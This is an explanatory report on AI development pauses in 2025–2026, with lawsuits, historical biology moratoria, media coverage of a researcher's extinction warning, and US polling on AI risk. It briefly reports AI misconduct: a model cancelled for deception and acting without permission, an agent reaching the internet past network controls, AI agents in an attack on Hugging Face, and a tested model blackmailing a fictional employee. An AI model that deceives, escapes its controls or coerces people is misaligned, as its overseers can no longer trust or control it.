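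The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs who have lost money or property seek an order against an unlawful business practice, but not damages. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023. The plaintiffs also say the companies are creating a public nuisance and failing to protect computers from break-ins. Another California law helps them because developers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

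Even so, the nonprofits are asking for a lot. The harm they can prove is mostly break-ins that companies have since dealt with, and the catastrophe they most want to prevent is a prediction. A judge might well prefer to leave a decision about a whole industry to the legislature.

State governments have brought similar cases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked the court to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Uthmeier invited Altman to support the request if he was serious about slowing down, according to Engadget. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models. That pause ended on 1 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other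 states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

Fear of losing such cases may make companies more careful, but no court has yet ordered a company to stop training. Insurers may not add much pressure either. The nonprofits quote a filing from 10 November in which Anthropic told the US financial regulator that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Insurers often make their customers take precautions, but they have no reason to do so for a loss they will not insure.

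### What made the difference?

The table sets out the main episodes, including those in which developers held nothing back.

| When | What came first | What developers held back | For how long | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI's own concerns | Full version of GPT-2 | 9 months | Fake news and other misuse |
| Mar 2023 | Open letter | Nothing | – | – |
| Sept 2025 | Hunger strikes | Nothing | – | – |
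| Mar 2026 | March of nearly 200 people | Nothing | – | – |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic's own tests | General release of Mythos Preview | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Hacking ability |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Compliance with the order |
| June 2026 | Government request | General release of GPT-5.6 | About a month at most | Compliance with the request |
| Aug 2026 | Hugging Face attack, early tests of Astra | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Safeguards had to catch up |
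| Sept 2026 | Agent reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's best models | Up to 11 days | Gap in network controls |
| Sept 2026 | White House Accord | Nothing | – | – |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Deception, acting without permission |
| Nov 2026 | Amodei's call for pacing | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Until January | To act on its own proposals |
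| Nov 2026 | Nonprofits' lawsuit | Nothing so far | – | – |

Accidents have interrupted training more than anything else has, but somebody still has to decide to stop, and rules written in advance make that decision easier. When Astra seemed close to the "Critical" level, OpenAI already had a document, first published in 2023, that required stronger safeguards for such a model. Outside pressure helped to spread these documents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish them, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the ones they publish. Public pressure may therefore have contributed to the pauses of 2026 through rules that companies adopted years earlier, even though nobody outside asked for those particular pauses.

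Employees probably have more influence than the table suggests. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over problems its own researchers had raised. Amodei signed the staff letter in July, and his September essay appeared within days of Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. These dates don't prove that staff changed his mind, since he had worried about the same dangers for years. But employees know about models that campaigners have never heard of, and companies badly want to keep their staff.

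It is harder to say what the marches achieved. Politicians and employees may have noticed them, and a company that gave in to a hunger strike would be unlikely to say so. But the protesters did not get the specific promises they wanted. The government got what it specifically demanded in June because it could punish a company that refused.

### The record models of November

Berkowitz recounts that Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At the end of the month, after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up.

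By mid-November both companies had released new top models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported eight days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra in September. The five-point rise took less than ten weeks, compared with about four months at the earlier trend of 14 points a year.

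The companies say they are slowing down all the same. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it was pacing both development and release, and that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Amodei wrote later that month that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic had also postponed a training run until January.

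Critics think the companies carried on much as before. Häggström's image of a driver who barely slows down fits the November scores fairly well. In September, Sacks had dared the companies to slow down by themselves. Both he and the campaigners can cite the same releases as proof that the promises were empty. Sacks concludes that the government should ignore the companies' warnings, while the campaigners think it should force the companies to stop.

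The November models are a poor test of the September promises, because both companies had probably done much of the work on them before 12 September. If the promises affect the public, the effect should appear in 2027, when the model whose training Anthropic postponed would otherwise have been on sale. The releases do show that the endorsements brought no immediate restraint, since both companies could have held their finished models back for a few months but did not.

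### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have stopped dangerous work before. In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria that might infect people. Historians know of no laboratory that broke the moratorium. It ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

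The moratorium was easy to keep. It covered a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and everyone knew that a conference would decide what happened next. Few laboratories could do the work, and several of the people who asked for the delay led the field and were postponing their own research. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976.

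The American pause on gain-of-function research was less voluntary. In the summer of 2014, staff at government laboratories may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and other staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop. The pause initially affected 21 projects, 10 of which the NIH later exempted. It lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such experiments replaced it.

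As at OpenAI, accidents came before that pause, and it held because the government was funding the research. It did not apply to laboratories with private or foreign funding. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so the US government cannot stop them by withholding grants. It would need a new law or an existing power, such as the export controls it used in June 2026.

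Commercial competition is the most obvious difference between the biologists of 1974 and AI companies, but they also differ in how much they could gain by breaking a moratorium in secret. A biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, and publishing it would have revealed the violation. An AI company can benefit from a forbidden model without telling anyone, by using it in its own research.

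## Is news coverage of AI risk clickbait?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of readers was smaller, but the posts still spread much further than earlier warnings from inside AI companies.

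Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worry more the more senior they are. Coxon began giving interviews the same day. He had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, and Gizmodo soon mocked him in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

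Some critics were angrier with the journalists than with Coxon. Most of these critics use "clickbait" to mean that reporters repeat frightening claims without checking them, because fear attracts readers. This is broader than the strict meaning, which is a headline that promises more than the article delivers.

### Did anyone ask for evidence?

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues that doomsday stories let news organisations chase clicks without challenging the rich and powerful. He writes that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence", and he mocks the *New York Times* for presenting the resignation as a whistleblower's "rebellion". The freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence".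 He calls such coverage criti-hype, meaning criticism that helps to promote a technology by exaggerating its power.

Reporters who cover AI made a similar complaint about Coxon himself. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) points out that Coxon published no emails or screenshots, named no project that anyone could shut down, and proposed no law. She quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed nothing that wasn't already public and so was not blowing the whistle. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy.

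How fair this is depends on which of Coxon's claims is in question. He said that people inside the companies think AI could kill everyone, and two of his former colleagues confirmed it under their own names. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were behaving irresponsibly. Interviewers should have pressed him for dates, documents and decisions to support that claim, which a former employee could provide and he did not. The claim that AI might actually kill everyone is a forecast, so leaked emails could not prove it. Reporters can still ask what would have to happen first, and how much evidence an event like the attack on Hugging Face provides.

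Some reporters did examine the warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after the resignation, explained the two main routes experts worry about: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. A report on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline noted that Hubinger "did not spell out" how AI might wipe people out. The Associated Press reported that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. In his *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), Hugh Linehan still found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

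Bode is less careful than some of the reporters he criticises. He writes that the press told people that software had gained human-level awareness, and that Coxon's main concern is that software "has gone sentient". But Coxon wrote about what AI systems would "soon" be able to do, and Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Bode also writes that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune". Coxon may have made one at OpenAI, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested.

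Forlini partly defends Coxon. She thinks his vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they would not feel that they needed proof before saying they were uneasy. That is a reason for employees to speak up early, but it doesn't justify journalists stopping at the first interview.

### A number without a method

Hubinger's 10% estimate spread more widely than his reasons for it. Josh Marshall, who edits Talking Points Memo, compares such estimates to students talking nonsense late at night, because nobody has a framework for assigning the probabilities. He connects the habit of making them with venture capital, where investors back ten improbable business plans in the hope that one will succeed. He agrees with Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting.

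Neither man thinks people should dismiss the warnings. Marcus wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but called his account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Marshall criticises left-leaning commentators who reflexively called the warnings propaganda from AI companies. He wants people to think harder about disasters short of extinction, such as an AI system taking over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone else out.

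A personal probability tells readers roughly how worried a well-informed person is, and it is harder to misread than a word like "serious". But it is not a measurement, and some of the coverage made this hard to see. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The same article then used the analogy of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The analogy explains well why people were alarmed, but engineers base their estimates for aircraft on tests and millions of past flights, and Hubinger has nothing comparable.

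The estimates also refer to different things. Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Elon Musk's up to 20% beside Dario Amodei's 25%. Hinton's figure is for human extinction, but Amodei's is for the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Amodei may therefore not be the most pessimistic of the three, even though his figure is the highest.

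Even accurate reporting of such numbers gives a skewed impression. An Anthropic researcher who announced that the risk was zero would have got little attention, so the estimates that reach the public are probably higher than a typical researcher's. Reporters can correct for this by also citing surveys of many researchers.

### Who counts as an expert?

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off such a panic. He thinks journalists assumed that the technology's makers must know best, and asked remarkably little about where their claims came from. His example is the 9 September edition of the BBC's *Newsnight*, where Hinton said Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

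Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Ball, journalists believe industry insiders, whether enthusiastic or terrified, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". He thinks audiences were ready to believe the insiders because writers since *Frankenstein* have told stories about artificial beings that turn on people. The 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", for example, ends with the robots wiping out humanity.

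Insiders are the right people to ask about some things, such as whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger said that it does not. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, argues that this statement was itself news because it came on the record from the person responsible for the work. Ball calls both Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers", which is a strange description of Hubinger, who runs the company's alignment research.

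But people who know how to train a language model don't necessarily know whether a virus could kill every human being, or how quickly engineers could regain control of a power grid. A virologist or a grid engineer knows more about those questions than Hubinger does. Bender and Ball are right that a story about human extinction needs more kinds of expert than AI companies employ. Their complaint applies equally to reports that rely on AI executives to predict cures for cancer.

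Stanciuc's report was also more careful about Coxon's position than many of its critics were. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they are under, but he did not call it fake. He believed that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. That proposal is more specific than Forlini acknowledges, though Coxon did not explain who would impose the ban.

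### Too much coverage, or too little?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accuses the media of false balance, which means treating two views as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reviews a documentary released that March. She says the film-makers gave disproportionate authority to people who are "flooding the zone with AI panic" and let them talk without any serious challenge.

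Her best evidence is a set of factual claims that the film-makers did not check.

- **Blackmail.** An interviewee said that one of Anthropic's models had learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got that result.
- **Sandwiches.** Another interviewee, like Kokotajlo, said that sandwich sellers face more regulation than AI developers. Weiss-Blatt points out that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. She is right, although those laws do not require a company to get permission before it trains a model.
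- **Water.** The journalist Karen Hao said that data centres put people at risk of running out of drinking water. Hao had earlier had to correct a figure for water use in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

The last of these concerns a harm that people attribute to AI today, so poor checking is not confined to stories about extinction.

Weiss-Blatt's argument about balance is weaker. She contrasts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She could have mentioned that Yudkowsky has written about AI risk for more than two decades, or that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share many of his fears, are also pioneers of AI. "False balance" describes a debate between a climate scientist and someone who denies that the planet is warming, but it is a poor description of disagreement among leading scientists.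 By her own account, the film also included Bender and several other critics of the industry, and two people who are very optimistic about AI.

Other journalists have thought the danger deserved more attention. Kelsey Piper argued this in Vox in 2018, in "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". The reaction to Coxon gives this view some support. Axios described millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, although researchers had been doing so in public for years. If millions were surprised in September 2026, earlier coverage had either not reached them or not convinced them.

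### Checking the headlines

Several outlets made mistakes in the first two days. Fortune gave the Associated Press report a headline about what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but the three years included his time at OpenAI. By Bode's count, he had been at Anthropic for only four months. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) conflates two people in its headline. Coxon quit, but he worked on pretraining and talked about the end of the decade. Hubinger, who works on safety and gave the ten-year estimate, did not quit.

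PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put that whole phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to an Anthropic researcher. The researcher, Hubinger, wrote something close, but not those words. The wording is also slightly muddled, because Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone, and a "chance" that it "could" do so is different and vaguer.

A mistake about dates matters more. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by reporting that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's timescale, but Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% over ten years and the same in every year. The chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is then

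1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%,

since only about 4.3 of the ten years would have passed. A reader who attached Hubinger's 10% to "this decade" would more than double the risk. Hubinger probably expects most of the danger to come later, when AI is more capable, which would make the error larger.

Other outlets did better. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* put quotation marks only around words that Hubinger had used. The article included his statement that the risk from present models is low, and MyJoyOnline put that statement in its second paragraph. The Associated Press left out the 10% figure, which an outlet seeking clicks would probably have included.

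Some of the mistakes made the story less frightening. In explaining how AI might kill people, Axios turned Hubinger's estimate into a "non-zero chance". Jones rounded "more than 10%" down to 10%, although his article complained about round numbers. None of these headlines is clickbait in the strict sense, because their most alarming phrase, "kill all humans", was Hubinger's own, and the articles reported what he had said. The errors seem to come from writing in a hurry about several posts at once.

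### Does fear sell?

The best experiments on headlines come from Upworthy, a website that became famous in the 2010s for stories that spread on social media. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random, and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, any consistent difference in clicks came from how the editors presented it. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these trials and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines, which had about 2.8 million clicks.

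They found that each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of a headline of average length by 2.3%. A positive word lowered the click rate by about 1%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or 32 more clicks for every 100,000 people who saw the headline.

Words linked to fear had the opposite effect from negative words in general. Robertson and colleagues used a dictionary that links words to emotions and compared headlines that differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

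| More words linked to | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |

The researchers predicted before seeing the data that fear would increase clicks, so it is hard to use their study as evidence that fear sells, although people often cite it that way. It is also hard to say what the study implies for a headline about AI killing everyone, since "kill" is both a negative word and a frightening one.

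Other features of a headline mattered more than either. Making a headline one standard deviation longer raised the odds of a click by about 4%, compared with 1.5% for the same increase in negative words. In one trial, the best of four headlines about comic-book superheroes got 59% more clicks than the worst. An editor who wanted more readers would gain far more by testing several headlines than by adding a frightening word to one.

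In a correction to the archive these trials came from, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that Upworthy's system had probably failed to randomize headlines properly between June 2013 and January 2014, which may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Robertson and colleagues' data cover those months, and they published their results before anyone had discovered the fault. If the system showed some headlines to keener readers, the published figure could be too high or too low.

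Unlike clicks, shares are visible to a person's friends. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) analysed 95,282 articles that the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Post* and the *New York Times* published between 2019 and 2021. Users shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as other articles. Negative articles got 98% more posts on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter.

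Watson and colleagues' study was observational. They allowed for an article's topic and other characteristics, but people may share bad news more because it is more important than good news. They suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that journalists who see their negative articles spreading will write more of them. Earlier findings were mixed, and one study found that positive articles were more likely to make the *New York Times*' most-emailed list.

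These results may not apply to news about AI in 2026. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may have been unusual. Its click rates fell as the site aged, perhaps because readers got used to the style, and the trials ended in 2015. Robertson and colleagues sorted the stories into topics such as entertainment, parenting and government, but technology was not one of them. Newspapers that depend on subscriptions also have less reason to care about a single click than a site that sells advertisements.

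Coxon's case suggests that fear alone is not enough to make a story spread. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a public warning about safety, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with another in February 2026, but neither caused nearly as strong a reaction. Fortune (2026) suggests that the public mood had changed, because a majority of Americans had turned against new data centres by the spring of 2026. Forlini also mentions the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the timing better than clickbait does, because journalists already knew that fear attracts readers. The post had also reached an enormous audience on X before most journalists had written about it.

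### What the coverage contains

Extinction took up too small a share of news articles about AI to crowd out other subjects, at least before 2025. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the release of ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which identified 16,312 articles (38%) that reported harm or possible harm from AI and sorted the harms into types.

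| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including mental health and over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abuse and violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

One article can count towards several types. About 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the sample, reported an existential risk, even though that category included wars and nuclear attacks that might follow a loss of control over AI. Articles about economic harm alone, such as lost jobs, were more than three times as common.

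These figures contradict the stronger version of the complaint, that talk of extinction leaves no room for anything else. Environmental harm, a present-day concern, did appear in only about a quarter as many articles as existential risk. But the count cannot show that one displaced the other, because an editor who dropped a story about extinction might have replaced it with one on an unrelated subject.

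Whether 3% is too much depends on how likely the danger is, which a content analysis cannot settle. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies would think 3% far too little, while someone who thinks the risk is imaginary would consider all 1,180 articles a waste of space.

The percentages are approximate. When Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's classifications against about a thousand hand-sorted examples, 14.6% were plainly wrong. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. The sample therefore leans towards free sites, which probably depend more on advertising, so if clickbait about extinction was common, the sample should have contained plenty of it.

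Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. The least politically biased outlets reported less on almost every type of risk. Strongly partisan outlets may use alarm to attract readers, or they may distrust technology companies more.

The same researchers compared American outlets more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). About 20% of American articles on AI's harms dealt with safety, failures and limitations, a category that includes both human extinction and ordinary malfunctions. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with easily bypassed safeguards. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm and extinction, but their most common subject was misuse of AI, which included complaints that governments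 or companies would use it to promote left-wing ideas.

Counts of this kind need care when they come from automatic monitors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs one that finds AI incidents and hazards in the news. It gave Coxon's resignation its own entry, OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), with an AI-written summary, although nothing had gone wrong with an AI system that day. Anyone who used the number of entries to measure how dangerous AI had become would therefore partly be measuring how much people were talking about the danger.

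Older studies found that news coverage of AI leaned towards optimism. Chuan, Tsai and Cho found that five major American newspapers discussed the benefits of AI more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018, though they were more specific about the risks. Fast and Horvitz found that 30 years of *New York Times* coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI grew towards the end of that period. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about current coverage.

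The older research best supports Bender's complaint about experts. In 2018, Oxford University's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as in universities and about six times as many as in government. Reporters relied on AI companies to explain the technology when most of the news about it was positive, and they did the same in September 2026 with Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, who had all worked for one company.

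## Does coverage of AI risk change what the public thinks and wants?

In late September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for pacing, about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The share was about the same in February, so there is little sign that the September coverage changed many minds. Experiments suggest that headlines about extinction make people take that danger slightly more seriously, but they give little support to the fear that such headlines distract people from AI's present harms.

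### Too fast, slow down, pause or stop

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow", the only other answers offered.

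People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government or anyone else to stop it. Other pollsters asked that month what should happen next, and the answers depended heavily on the choices offered. Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing down would be good or bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Politico asked more than 2,000 people about a pause (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). A third survey gave people four options for the pace of development (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

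| What people agreed with | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac | 86% |
| Slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac | 77% |
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC | 64% |
| Slowing down would be a good thing | Reuters/Ipsos | 55% |
| AI is now advanced enough that development should pause | Politico | 48% |
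| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac | 30% |

The 77% and the 30% come from the same Quinnipiac question. The Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full result: 30% chose to stop, 47% to slow down, 14% to keep the present pace and 5% to speed up. A campaigner can truthfully cite this as 77% support for restraint, though an opponent can correctly reply that most people did not choose a halt. Some of the 48% who accepted a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

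Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 77% and the 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll comes from people without an opinion. Only 13% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Among people who took a side, 81% favoured slowing down in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 80% in Quinnipiac's.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed from 16 to 18 September wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac found much more support for stopping, probably because its question described a temporary halt.

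Support for restraint is also less firm when people think about China. Most people in the CBS survey wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China but also to slow down. Both can happen only if China slows down too or is already well behind. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, while 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% favored safe and responsible development and 23% favored staying ahead of the rest of the world. Neither of these last two results shows what Americans would want if China refused to slow down, the case on which Lifland and Amodei disagree.

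### How many people expect extinction?

Answers to questions about extinction vary even more widely. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About two-thirds of respondents in Politico's poll saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but only 17% were almost certain that it could. Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about several dangers, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

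A person could consistently give all of these answers. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be very concerned, but would not call extinction likely. A poll on concern therefore cannot show how many people share Hubinger's estimate. Politico's poll also does not support Futurism's headline for Landymore's article, because people who see a moderate chance of disaster have not said that they are terrified.

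Americans worry more about other harms. In the October survey, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that many jobs would disappear, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

Few voters treat AI as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

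That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, about one in 18 ranked AI highly. Because the percentages are rounded, the true difference could easily be zero. Expecting AI to end humanity apparently made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

Indifference is only one possible explanation for the low ranking. Voters may think extinction is a long way off, or give pollsters an answer they have never thought much about. They may also see nobody worth voting for on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. The low ranking helps explain how Trump can oppose a slowdown that most Americans say they would like. The survey predates the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI may have moved up voters' lists since.

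### Polls before and after the September news

Reuters and Ipsos provide the best comparison, because they asked the same question in August and again from 17 to 20 September. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since they first asked in March. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the margin for the difference between two such surveys is larger:

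√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

Pollsters therefore cannot be sure whether a 3-point rise is due to chance or to about 8 million adults changing their minds.

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in a March Quinnipiac poll, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. In late September, Quinnipiac's figure was 53%. Opinion on this question had worsened considerably in the year before the September news, then hardly changed.

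최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that Quinnipiac did find a change on another question, with opposition to a new data centre nearby rising from 65% in March to 72% in September. The September survey covered 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce between two surveys of this size, but electricity prices and local campaigns could explain it at least as well as talk of extinction.

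Gallup (2026) also found opinion of AI worsening before September. The share of Americans who believed that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. These figures are much lower than Quinnipiac's because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and 52% did. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was growing among young adults, who worried about jobs.

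Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI at different times in 2026. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May figures come from YouGov's survey of Americans for *The Economist* (2026).

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
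| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The apparent rise in concern in the spring, and its fall just as the warnings peaked, is more likely to reflect the polls' answer options than a change in opinion. Pew let people say they were not sure, and without that option some of the 16% who chose it would have had to pick a side. Small changes in a question also matter when the pollster is the same. About three weeks after its May survey, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, and the share answering "too quickly" was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the total must have been below 71%. An early 2026 Fox News survey asked registered voters about the "use" of AI rather than its development, and 6 in 10 thought it was moving too quickly.

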